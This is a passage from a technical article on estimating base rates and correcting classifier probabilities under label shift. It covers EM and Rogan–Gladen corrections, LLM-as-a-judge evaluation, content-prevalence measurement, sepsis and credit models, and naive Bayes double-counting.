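| Diabetes | 24.8 | 31.3 | 67.4 | 76.3 | 78.3 |
| Breast cancer | 18.0 | 26.2 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Liver disorders | 24.6 | 21.5 | 68.0 | 75.7 | 79.1 |

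Accuracy rose from 67.4% to 76.3%, but assigning every case to the larger class would have given 80%. On the diabetes and liver data, even correction with the true prior fell short of 80%. It would have reached 80% if the network's posteriors had been exact, so most of the remaining error came from the network's scores, not from the estimated prior.

### Why calibration decides which method wins

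*Multi-Label Quantification* reports that EM performed best in a data challenge on estimating class shares, and *QuaPy* calls it one of the most effective methods in many experiments. But Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani (2020) found in *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm* that EM improved the priors and posteriors only when there were very few classes and the classifier was calibrated. With more classes or uncalibrated scores, it converged slowly or not at all and often made the estimates worse.

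EM can misestimate the base rate if the classifier's scores are poorly calibrated. Suppose the message filter is overconfident and gives flagged messages a score of 0.99 and unflagged ones 0.01. These scores imply that it catches 99% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. EM relies on these implied rates, so it estimates a base rate of (0.0585 − 0.01)/(0.99 − 0.01), or 4.9%, when the true rate is 1%. The confusion-matrix method isn't affected, because the developer measures the real error rates on labelled cases.

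Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, describe two papers from 2020 that compare EM with confusion-matrix methods. Amr Alexandari and colleagues found that EM consistently beat two confusion-matrix methods when they first calibrated the classifier with a map that includes a constant for each class. Saurabh Garg and colleagues showed that EM and the confusion-matrix approach match the same distributions, but the confusion matrix also serves as a calibration map, while EM needs a separate one. They also found that EM needs calibrated probabilities for every class, not just for the classifier's top choice.

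Zhang, Batista and Kanhere propose an incremental method that first accepts the classifier's most confident predictions and counts the classes among them. It then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident, corrects each one's class probabilities using the running count as the prior, and adds the most probable class to the count. Finally, it corrects all the cases again using the resulting count as the prior and recounts the classes.

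The test used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with 50 random sets of new class shares. The developer had 2,500 labelled cases for calibration. The shifts in the table are extreme. In one example of such a shift, a single class had 44% of the cases and several had almost none. The table gives the average squared error, multiplied by 1,000, in estimating the ratio of each class's new share to its old one.

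| Calibration | Confusion matrix | EM | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
| Temperature only | 5.03 | 9.53 | 7.57 |
| Temperature and a constant per class | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| A multiplier and a constant per class | 4.07 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Classify and count had an error of 50.1. The confusion matrix was the best choice for uncalibrated scores and the worst for well-calibrated ones. The paper's claim that the incremental method consistently outperforms EM is a little too strong. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the incremental method was usually slightly worse than EM when the scores were uncalibrated or had only a temperature correction.

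The method also needs an accurate classifier, because it counts each case entirely towards its most probable class. On the two-score message filter, it would count all 585 flagged messages as harmful. Correcting to a prior of 5.85% gives each flagged message a 52.8% probability of harm, so the method would count them all as harmful again. The final estimate would still be 5.85%, no better than classify and count.

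Better priors raised accuracy only slightly under extreme shifts and didn't change it significantly under milder ones. Average sensitivity across classes fell markedly under extreme shifts, because correction makes a classifier less likely to choose a class that has become rare.

Another line of work adds a prior over the possible priors. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) adds imaginary cases to every class in each round of EM before calculating the shares, so that a few odd cases can't push a share to zero. The algorithm adjusts the number of imaginary cases as it runs. On image benchmarks with 100 and 1,000 classes, the estimated shares were up to 40% closer to the true ones than those of the best earlier methods, measured by KL divergence. A version that updates after every new case, without storing the old ones, was up to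 12% closer.

### Correcting language-model judges

Developers now often use one language model to grade another's answers. The grading model is a classifier, and the share of correct answers is the base rate the developer wants to know. The share of answers the grading model marks correct is the classify-and-count estimate, which has the same flaw as the flagged share of messages.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the Rogan–Gladen correction with prediction-powered inference, a family of methods that take the judge's approval rate on all answers and subtract the average gap between the judge and human graders on a labelled subset. Suppose people label a random sample of ordinary messages and find that 1% are harmful, while the filter flags 5.85%. The gap is 4.85 points. If the filter also flags 5.85% of the remaining messages,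 subtracting the gap gives an estimate of 1%.

The comparison used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. Chen and colleagues took three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict the votes. They treated a random 10% of the votes as labelled. The predictions had a Youden's J of only 0.14 to 0.46. The table gives the average width of the 90% confidence interval for the share of votes that one model won.

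| Method | Width of interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Tuned version and two equivalent methods | 0.27 to 0.30 |

A share can only be between 0 and 1, so an interval 0.76 wide is almost uninformative. Chen and colleagues also prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. But judges this weak added practically nothing to the human votes. With 41 to 49 labelled votes, the usual formula gives an interval about 0.25 wide from the human votes alone, which is about as good as the best methods did here.

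The proof for prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of the ones the developer wants to measure, so the method can fail under label shift. Suppose the labelled messages are the ones that users reported, of which 23.5% are harmful. The filter flags 25.0% of them, which is 1.5 points too high. The filter also flags 5.85% of ordinary messages, and subtracting 1.5 points from that gives an estimate of 4.4%, when the true rate is 1%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 1% because it uses the filter's sensitivity and false positive rate, which label shift does not change.

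*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model it grades can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a judge approves 90% of two models' right answers, but 50% of model A's wrong answers and only 20% of model B's, perhaps because A's mistakes sound more plausible. A is right 60% of the time and B 65%, so the judge approves 74% of A's answers and 65.5% of B's. If the developer uses A's error rates for both, the corrected accuracies are 60% for A and 39% for B. The correction puts B, the better model, 21 points behind A, compared with 8.5 points behind on the raw approval rates.

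Fiedler found such differences. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, one judge had a J of 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. On mathematics questions, the same judge's J was 0.64 for Gemma and 0.67 for Qwen. Fiedler recommends checking J separately for each model before sharing error rates, but this requires some of the labelling that sharing was meant to avoid.

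A correction also needs enough labels of both kinds. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) measured how often four language models recommend products that aren't in a shop's or website's catalog. Another language model judged whether each product was in the catalog, and a person labelled 201 items to measure the judge's errors. Only three of the labelled films were missing from the catalog, so one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from those three labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction then gave negative hallucination rates for three of the four models.

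Ravikumar had chosen the judge by its net bias, the difference between the share it reports and the share that people report. The judge wrongly accepted 8 items and wrongly rejected 16, so its 24 errors changed the overall share by only 4 points. Net bias is a sensible criterion for a count, but the errors cancel only near the base rate of the sample used to measure them. The message filter's flagged share is exactly right when a third of messages are harmful. It is almost six times the true share when 1% are harmful, and too low, at 73%, when 80% are.

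### A judge that flags nothing

When sensitivity is low, the correction is large and uncertain. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a system that takes food and drink orders by chat, with an automatic check on each conversation. In one batch, people found nine recurring problems, of which the check had caught two. If such a check flags 10% of conversations and never flags a good one, a sensitivity of 18% to 22% implies that 45% to 56% of conversations are defective. If it wrongly flags 5% of good conversations, the range is 29% to 38%. Zhang, Wang and Lei treat these figures as rough because they never measured the false positive rate, and because their sensitivity is the share of problem types caught, not the share of defective conversations.

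In a batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the flagged share is zero, the numerator of the formula is −f, so the estimate is zero or negative whatever the true rate is. Zhang, Wang and Lei conclude that nobody can put any limit on the true rate using only a check that flags nothing. That holds if the check's sensitivity is unknown or zero, as it seemed to be here. If the check reliably caught 20% of defective conversations, no flags in 100 would still mean that the defect rate was probably below 15%.

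The judge had noticed most of the defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes described a problem with the shopping cart or confirming the order. But its scoring form had no category for such problems, and the final check ignored its scores and notes. That check failed a conversation only if the system crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. If the developers had counted the notes, they would have had a signal they could then correct.

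### Measuring rule-breaking content on a platform

Pinterest uses a language model to estimate what share of views goes to posts that break each of its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company samples new posts every day. Violations are rare, so a sample chosen by views alone would contain few of them. The system is therefore more likely to select posts that other classifiers give high risk scores. It then weights each post by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a post that is ten times as likely to enter the sample counts a tenth as much. In three policy areas, this selection method made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample, and the weighting kept the estimate unbiased.

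The weights don't remove the language model's own mistakes, and for a rare class, false positives cause most of the error. Suppose 0.1% of views go to violating posts, and the model catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The measured share is 0.19%, and slightly more than half of that comes from false positives. If the model caught only 50%, the measured share would be 0.15%, still above the true 0.1%. Pinterest therefore tunes the model's instructions mainly to lower the false positive rate.

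Pinterest doesn't always apply the Rogan–Gladen correction. Dobi and colleagues report the raw figure until the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share, or until the model's disagreement with human reviewers is nearly as large as the changes they want to detect. One reason is that measuring a false positive rate as low as 0.1% to within a tenth of its value would require reviewers to check about 384,000 harmless posts, while Pinterest's daily samples for the three areas run from 10,000 to 100,000.

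A mistake on a post with a million views distorts the result as much as mistakes on a thousand posts with a thousand views each. If the model errs more often on popular or borderline posts, error rates from an ordinary test set will be wrong for this estimate. Dobi and colleagues avoid this problem by having people check posts from the same weighted sample.

Changing the language model also changes the error rates. In one policy area, the sensitivity of the models Dobi and colleagues tried ranged from 14 points below that of a single human reviewer to 4 points above it. Because label errors inflate the figures for rare violations, they treat a sudden rise as suspect. They relabel the same posts and send the positives that most influence the result to experts. The experts find that most of the false positives are borderline rather than harmless, so an inflated figure may still reflect a worse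 experience for users. Pinterest still counts these posts as errors because the figure is supposed to measure violations of its written rules.

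## Whether likelihoods stay fixed when class proportions change

Correcting a score for a new base rate and estimating that base rate from unlabelled cases both depend on label shift, meaning that P(class) may change but P(x | class) doesn't. Under this assumption, the message filter would have a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% wherever a platform used it.

Another kind of change is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but P(class | x) stays the same. For example, some message texts may become rarer or more common, while a message with a given text is as likely to be harmful as before. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) classifies concept shift as a change in both P(x | class) and P(class | x).

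### One corrected score in three settings

Suppose a developer builds the filter on a platform where 5% of messages are harmful. Of 100,000 messages, it flags 4,500 of the 5,000 harmful ones and 4,750 of the 95,000 harmless ones, so a flagged message has a 48.6% probability of being harmful. On a second platform, only 1% of messages are harmful. Adjusting for the new base rate gives odds of 18 to 99 that a flagged message is harmful, which is a probability of 15.4%. That figure may be wrong, depending on why the second platform has fewer harmful messages.

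Perhaps scam gangs write the harmful messages, and the second platform has fewer gangs using the same scripts. This would be label shift, and 15.4% would be correct.

Alternatively, "harmful" may mean that the platform's reviewers would remove the text after reading it. Users of the second platform rarely write the kind of text that the filter flags, but the reviewers judge each kind of text as before, which makes this a case of covariate shift. The reviewers would still remove 48.6% of the flagged messages, so the original score was right and the correction makes it wrong.

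Finally, senders of harmful messages may have learned which phrases trigger the filter and changed their wording, while harmless users may have picked up some of those phrases. Suppose that sensitivity falls to 60% and the false positive rate rises to 10%. The filter then flags 600 harmful and 9,900 harmless messages, so the posterior is 5.7%.

| Second platform, per 100,000 messages | Flagged | Harmful among them | True posterior | Corrected score |
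|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer gangs, same scripts | 5,850 | 900 | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| Flagged kinds of text are rarer | 934 | 454 | 48.6% | 15.4% |
| Senders changed their wording | 10,500 | 600 | 5.7% | 15.4% |

In the covariate shift row, the filter catches only 45% of harmful messages and flags 0.5% of harmless ones, although neither the filter nor the reviewers have changed. Under covariate shift, sensitivity and the false positive rate usually change with the base rate.

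The errors can be worse if the developer also has to estimate the base rate. After the change in wording, the filter flags 10.5% of messages. With the old error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula then gives an estimated base rate of 6.5%, and the corrected posterior for a flagged message becomes 55%, almost ten times the true figure.

The choice between label shift and covariate shift doesn't matter when the input determines the class. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that both assumptions can hold in that case. If every text is either always or never harmful, its true probability of being harmful is 0 or 1, and multiplying the odds by a constant changes neither value.

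### What causes what

One way to choose between the assumptions is to ask whether the class produces the input or the input produces the class. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) uses handwritten digits as an example. A person's intention to write a 7 leads to hand movements that produce the image. The way people draw 7s doesn't depend on how often they need one, so P(image | 7) should stay the same when 7s become more common, while P(7 | image) should rise.

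*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to medicine. The population determines how common a disease is, and the disease produces the symptoms and test results. If flu becomes twice as common, flu patients should still have fever about as often as before. When the features cause the class instead, the class is often a later event, such as a death. Smoking, age and blood pressure help to cause heart attacks, so a town with fewer heart attacks probably has fewer smokers, and label shift would be a strange assumption there.

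A message filter's labels may record the sender's intention to cheat, which comes before the text, or a reviewer's decision to remove the text, which comes after it. A developer therefore needs to know how the training labels were assigned before choosing a correction.

The causal argument can fail even when the class comes first. *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (2018) points out that "7" is a label for many different intentions, not really the cause of the image. Some of those intentions produce a 7 with a dash through it. If a classifier is trained only on plain 7s and later used on dashed ones, P(image | 7) will have changed, although people still turn each intention into an image in the same way. A disease is also a label for many states, from mild to severe.

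The way cases are selected can also change the likelihoods. Suppose a clinic accepts patients based only on symptoms that the classifier also sees. Among patients with any given set of symptoms, the share who are ill is then the same inside the clinic as outside. This is covariate shift, even though the disease caused the symptoms.

### Diagnostic tests and prevalence

Doctors routinely take a test's accuracy from one study and use it in another setting, so medicine has a lot of data on whether likelihoods stay fixed. The usual teaching is that they do. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends treating sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false positive rate) as "inherently stable", but says that study design and population can make them vary with prevalence, the medical term for the base rate.

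In practice, likelihoods often vary with class proportions. Across 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests, compared within groups of similar tests, higher prevalence went with higher sensitivity and lower specificity. Compared with the quarter of studies with the lowest prevalence, the quarter with the highest had 1.47 times the odds of detecting a true case and 0.47 times the odds of correctly clearing a healthy person. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the lowest quarter would have about 85% and 81% in the highest, and its likelihood ratio for a positive result would fall from 8 to about 4.5.

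The effect isn't universal. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses (pooled studies of one test) in which about a third showed a significant association. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point of prevalence. Some changes were large. For CT scans that look for blood clots in the lungs, sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and specificity fell from 97% to 58% as prevalence went from 25% to 82%. If 30% of the patients scanned have a clot, the likelihood ratio estimated for that prevalence is 18, and a positive scan gives a posterior of 89%. Using the ratio of 6.2 from a setting with 57% prevalence would give 73%.

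Prevalence can't be the direct cause. Sensitivity concerns only ill people, so adding healthy people to a study does nothing to it. Something else has to differ between places with many patients and places with few. The most common explanation is the mix of mild and severe cases. Suppose a test is wrong for 1% of people who are clearly healthy or clearly ill, and for 30% of borderline people on either side:

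| Per 1,000 people | General practice | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly healthy | 900 | 400 |
| Borderline, healthy | 60 | 200 |
| Borderline, ill | 30 | 150 |
| Clearly ill | 10 | 250 |
| Prevalence | 4% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 77% | 88% |
| False positive rate | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| Likelihood ratio | 27 | 8 |

The test works the same way on each kind of person in both places, but sensitivity is higher at the clinic because its patients are sicker, and the false positive rate is higher because general practitioners refer people who look as if they might be ill. The 6,909 studies found differences in the same directions.

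Errors in the reference standard, the method used to determine who is ill, can produce part of the pattern even if the test and the patients don't change. Suppose a test detects 90% of ill people and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones, and the reference standard wrongly classifies 1% of healthy people as ill. At a prevalence of 1%, nearly half of the people classified as ill are healthy, and the test's measured sensitivity is 48%. At a prevalence of 40%, the measured sensitivity is 89%.

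A reader's reply in CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, offers another explanation, that settings with low prevalence require very high specificity. If doctors there choose stricter tests or cut-offs for that reason, the association comes from their choices and doesn't show that a given test behaves differently. This could explain some of the pattern, but not why a single test would differ between groups of patients. In one study cited in *The spectrum effect*, a positive exercise test for heart disease had a likelihood ratio of 17.0 in people with systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, and 3.8 in people with higher pressure. At a prior of 30%, those ratios give posteriors of 88% and 62%.

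### A sepsis alarm in several hospitals

Hundreds of US hospitals have used a model from the records company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, much lower than the developer had reported.

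A different base rate can't explain a lower AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on how many patients have sepsis. The definition of sepsis may explain part of the gap. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the researchers used criteria from the CDC and Medicare, while the developer's definition relied on treatment and care. A researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition, based on billing codes, was imprecise. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, a study of another model in one health system, also found that discrimination and precision varied substantially with the definition. When the definition of the class changes, P(x | class) changes too, and correcting the prior doesn't fix this.

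Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems, this time with one definition of sepsis throughout (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). They set each system's cut-off so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The likelihood ratios in the table are calculated from their figures.

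| Health system | Sepsis rate | Cut-off (0 to 100) | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 3.5 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 5 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 10 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 15 | 20% |

At MetroHealth, 20% of alerts were correct. If MetroHealth differed from Michigan only in its prior, Michigan's likelihood ratio would also hold there, and the figure would be 6%. The AUC also ranged from 0.82 to 0.92.

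Each health system had fine-tuned the model on its own past patients, so the comparison is between four related models. Even so, different priors alone don't explain the cut-offs. If each version gave correct posteriors and only the prior differed, the cut-off for 60% sensitivity would be higher in Michigan than at MetroHealth, because sepsis is more common in Michigan. Instead, Michigan's cut-off is less than half of MetroHealth's.

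Wong and colleagues think the model is better at recognizing sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in the hospital. At Emory and MetroHealth, most cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% in Michigan. Patients in Michigan and Oregon also had more complicated illnesses and stayed longer. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the median patient received 93 scores in Michigan but 11 at MetroHealth. More scores give a patient without sepsis more chances to cross the cut-off, which probably accounts for some of Michigan's false alarms.

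The signs of sepsis can also differ between departments of one hospital. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, 95.1% of clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. Part of that gap may come from differences in patient numbers, since smaller groups yield fewer significant results even when the associations are equally strong.

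### Loans made in 2013 and 2016

Label shift looks doubtful in credit scoring because a borrower's income and debts help to cause a default. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained three kinds of model on 134,804 loans that the US lender LendingClub made in 2013, then tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3%. They fixed their thresholds and rules before interpreting any results.

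The models ranked borrowers as well in 2016 as in 2013, with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.65 on 2013 loans and 0.62 to 0.66 on 2016 loans. But their probabilities for the 2016 loans were far too low, with calibration errors of 7 to 8 percentage points. Shoeibi and colleagues added a single constant to the log-odds of every score to make the average prediction equal the 2016 default rate, which cut the calibration error by 64% to 93%. A prior correction also adds one constant to every log-odds, so this result is consistent with a change in the prior alone.

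The evidence that likelihoods stayed fixed is weaker than it seems, because these models barely separate borrowers who default from those who don't. Judging from the Brier scores, defaulters in 2013 scored only about 4 points higher on average than other borrowers. Under label shift, where the likelihoods stay fixed, a rise of 7.7 points in the default rate would therefore lift the average score by about 0.3 points. If the economy had instead made every kind of borrower riskier by the same factor, with no change in who applied, the average score wouldn't have moved. The data would look almost the same in both cases, and one constant would correct the scores in either.

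Shoeibi and colleagues checked for deeper changes by retraining the models on 2016 loans, which raised the AUC by only 0.008 to 0.016. They also changed some labels artificially to see how large a change had to be for their method to detect it. The method responded clearly only to the largest change, and only for one kind of model, so they don't rule out smaller changes.

It is also unclear why the default rate rose. The dataset includes only loans whose outcome was settled by some unknown date. A loan that defaults may be settled years before one that the borrower repays on schedule, so defaults could be overrepresented among recent loans. If selection into the dataset depended only on the outcome, it would produce exact label shift, and the corrected scores would fit the dataset but overstate the risk of the lender's actual loans.

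### Heavier policing and the likelihood ratio

Likelihoods can also differ between two groups with the same base rate, so there is no prior to correct. Pollanen models a tool that counts risk markers, such as earlier arrests, and labels a person high risk if the count reaches a threshold. In both group A and group B, 3% of people would commit a violent offense, and those people have the same number of markers in each group. Police watch group B more closely, so people there who wouldn't offend pick up more markers. Each of ten markers applies to 15% of the people who wouldn't offend in group A and 35% in group B.

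| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
| Correct labels at a 3% base rate | 64% | 11% |

If a tool required three independent markers, it would falsely label 0.15³ or 0.3% of harmless people in group A and 0.35³ or 4.3% in group B. Each marker is little more than twice as common in group B, but the false positive rate is 13 times as high because a person needs all three markers to get the label. Pollanen proves that the ratio between the two false positive rates grows exponentially with the number of markers, as long as the threshold stays at a fixed share of them.

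The size of the gap depends on the assumptions. People in group B who would offend probably also have more contact with the police. When Pollanen raises the prevalence of markers among them from 68% to 75%, sensitivity in group B rises to about 72%, but the group's likelihood ratio is still about a twelfth of group A's.

The COMPAS data from Florida match the direction of the model's predictions. Black defendants averaged 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants (3.54 against 1.96) and had 2.9 times the false positive rate. Pollanen calls this an illustration, not proof that policing caused the difference. That caution is needed because the model assumes equal base rates, and the two groups in Florida had different re-arrest rates.

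### Checks and weaker assumptions

A developer can sometimes tell from unlabelled cases that the label shift assumption is wrong. Under label shift, the score distribution in the new setting must be a mixture of the two classes' old distributions. Suppose that in testing, 60% of harmful messages scored high and 30% scored in the middle, compared with 1% and 4% of harmless ones. In the new setting, 4% of messages score high and 10% score in the middle. The high scores imply that (4 − 1)/(60 − 1), or 5%, of messages are harmful, but the middle scores imply (10 − 4)/(30 − 4), or 23%, so no single base rate fits both.

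*The Law of Total Odds* (Tasche, 2013) gives an exact condition for whether, with two classes, any base rate fits under the maximum-likelihood method that EM computes. For a filter that only flags or doesn't flag, the flagged share must lie between the false positive rate and the sensitivity, here 5% and 90%. The platform with rarer flagged texts fails this check because the filter flags only 0.9% of its messages. The platform where senders changed their wording passes at 10.5%, although its corrected scores are badly wrong. Failing the check is therefore useful evidence that the likelihoods changed, but passing it is only weak evidence that they stayed fixed.

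Tasche also shows that label shift is a stronger assumption than the correction needs. The correction is valid if the relative odds, meaning the posterior odds divided by the prior odds, stay the same for each input. By Bayes' theorem, that quantity is the likelihood ratio. Both likelihoods can change as long as their ratio doesn't:

| Kind of message | Harmful, before | Harmless, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, after | Ratio |
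|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a threat | 60% | 10% | 48% | 8% | 6 |
| Short greeting | 30% | 30% | 44% | 44% | 1 |
| Other | 10% | 60% | 8% | 48% | 1/6 |

Greetings have become more common in both classes, so label shift does not hold, but the corrected posterior of every message is still right. The weaker assumption does not guarantee better estimates, however. In a real example that Tasche cites, averaging the uncorrected probabilities estimated the base rate better than the method based on relative odds, though both estimates were poor.

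If the developer knows the new base rate from another source, there is more than one way to fit the scores to it. In *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers*, Tasche (2025) constructs an example with 17 credit grades in which the default rate rises from 1% to 5% and the new mix of grades doesn't fit label shift. The usual correction gives an average default probability of 6% instead of 5%. It also implies an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.80 on the original data. Tasche prefers methods that match both the known default rate and the original AUC. That seems reasonable for a bank that wants cautious estimates, but it works only if the AUC is stable, which it wasn't in the sepsis study.

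In *Shift Happens*, Heiser, Allikivi and Kull (2021) make no assumption about the type of shift. They adjust the scores until the average prediction for each class equals its known share, and prove that this lowers the loss on the new cases if the shares are exactly right and the adjustment suits the loss. To guarantee a lower Brier score, they add a constant to each class's scores, but this can produce negative probabilities and raise the log loss. To guarantee a lower log loss, they multiply each class's scores by a constant, then rescale each case's scores to add up to 1. With two classes, this multiplies all the odds by the same number, as Shoeibi and colleagues did for the loans.

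For the three platforms, where 1% of messages are harmful, the methods give a flagged message these probabilities:

| Second platform | True posterior | Prior correction | Matched to the known base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer gangs, same scripts | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| Flagged kinds of text are rarer | 48.6% | 15.4% | 48.6% |
| Senders changed their wording | 5.7% | 15.4% | 9.0% |

Matching reproduces the prior correction under label shift and leaves the scores alone under covariate shift, because their average is already 1%. After the change in wording, matching does better than the prior correction but is still wrong, because one constant can't correct two error rates that have changed separately. It also gives unflagged messages a probability of 0.06% when 0.4% of them are harmful.

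New labels can show whether the likelihoods have changed, and it may not take many. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to validate the sepsis model on its own patients before relying on it. On the second platform, the developer could have reviewers read 200 randomly chosen flagged messages. About 31 should be harmful if label shift holds, about 97 if the only change is that the flagged kinds of text have become rarer, and about 11 if senders have changed their wording.

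## Whether evidence from several sources can be multiplied

Counting a likelihood ratio twice gives a wrong posterior, even if the ratio is the same in use as in testing. This is a risk whenever several pieces of evidence bear on one case, such as a filter's flag and a complaint from the message's recipient.

For two pieces of evidence, Bayes' theorem needs the probability of seeing both of them in each class. That probability splits into two steps:

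P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H and E₁)

The same holds for not-H, so the posterior odds are

prior odds × [P(E₁ | H) / P(E₁ | not H)] × [P(E₂ | H and E₁) / P(E₂ | not H and E₁)]

This is true of any evidence. The last factor is the likelihood ratio of E₂ given E₁. If the two pieces are conditionally independent given the class, E₁ doesn't change the probability of E₂ within either class, so the last factor becomes the ordinary likelihood ratio of E₂. An analyst can then measure the two ratios separately and multiply them.

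Suppose recipients complain about 20% of harmful messages and 2% of harmless ones, whether or not the filter flags them. A complaint then has a likelihood ratio of 10. Multiplying this by the flag's ratio of 18 gives 180, which raises a prior of 1% to 64.5%. Flags and complaints are correlated across all messages, since the filter flags 12.8% of messages that draw complaints but only 5.85% of messages overall. The ratios can still be multiplied because this correlation arises only from harmful messages being more likely to draw both flags and complaints.

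Naive Bayes applies the rule to every feature of an input:

posterior odds = prior odds × Π_j [P(x_j | harmful) / P(x_j | harmless)]

Here x_j is the j-th feature, such as whether a certain word appears, and the developer estimates each ratio by counting. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that features are independent within a class, which they rarely are. A message that contains "wire" is more likely to contain "transfer", whether it is harmful or not.

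### Counting the same flag again

Suppose a platform runs several copies of its filter and multiplies their likelihood ratios:

| Times the flag is counted | Likelihood ratio used | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 15.4% |
| 2 | 324 | 76.6% |
| 3 | 5,832 | 98.3% |

The correct probability is 15.4% in every row. A copy flags everything the original flags, harmful or harmless, so the second flag has a likelihood ratio of 1 given the first.

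Real filters are seldom exact copies of each other. Suppose a second filter has the same error rates as the first and was trained on similar messages. Of the messages the first filter flags, the second also flags 95% of the harmful ones and 50% of the harmless ones.

| | Share of harmful | Share of harmless | True ratio | Multiplied ratio | True posterior | Posterior from multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
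| Both flag | 85.5% | 2.5% | 34.2 | 324 | 25.7% | 76.6% |
| Only one flags | 9% | 5% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Neither flags | 5.5% | 92.5% | 0.059 | 0.011 | 0.06% | 0.01% |

Multiplying the filters' evidence is almost right when they disagree but badly wrong when they agree. Nearly all of the error in the top row, where both filters flag the message, comes from harmless messages. If the filters were independent, both would flag 81% of harmful messages, which is close to the true 85.5%, but only 0.25% of harmless ones, a tenth of the true share.

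Shared false positives also limit how strong the evidence from any number of filters can be. Suppose 1% of harmless messages quote a scam in order to warn others, and every filter flags them. If all the filters flag a message, the likelihood ratio is then at most 100, so at a base rate of 1% the posterior probability of a scam is at most 50.3%. Multiplying the ratios of five such filters would give more than 99.99%.

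### Right class, wrong probability

Naive Bayes almost always counts overlapping evidence more than once, yet it often classifies well. Hand and Yu (2001), in *Idiot's Bayes*, review the practical evidence and theoretical explanations for this. Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, compared naive Bayes with three other learning methods of the time on 28 public datasets. Its average accuracy was 79.1%, against 76.2% to 77.6% for the others. They also measured how strongly pairs of features depended on each other within classes, and found that the average strength explained at most 4% of the variation in naive Bayes's advantage.

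Naive Bayes can choose the right class even when its probability estimates are poor, because the right class only needs to have the highest estimate. For example, if the true probability of a class is 0.51 and naive Bayes estimates 0.99, the estimate is far too high but the decision is correct.

They illustrate this with two equally common classes and three features, A, B and C, where B is a copy of A, and A and C are conditionally independent given the class. Let p be the probability of the positive class given A alone, and q its probability given C alone. The correct posterior odds are p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q), but naive Bayes squares the first factor. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.4, the correct posterior is 61% and naive Bayes gives 78%, so both choose the same class. With q = 0.2, the correct posterior is 37% and naive Bayes gives 58%, so it chooses the wrong class. At p = 0.7, this happens only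 when q is between 0.155 and 0.3. Over all possible values of p and q, naive Bayes chooses the wrong class in just under a tenth of cases.

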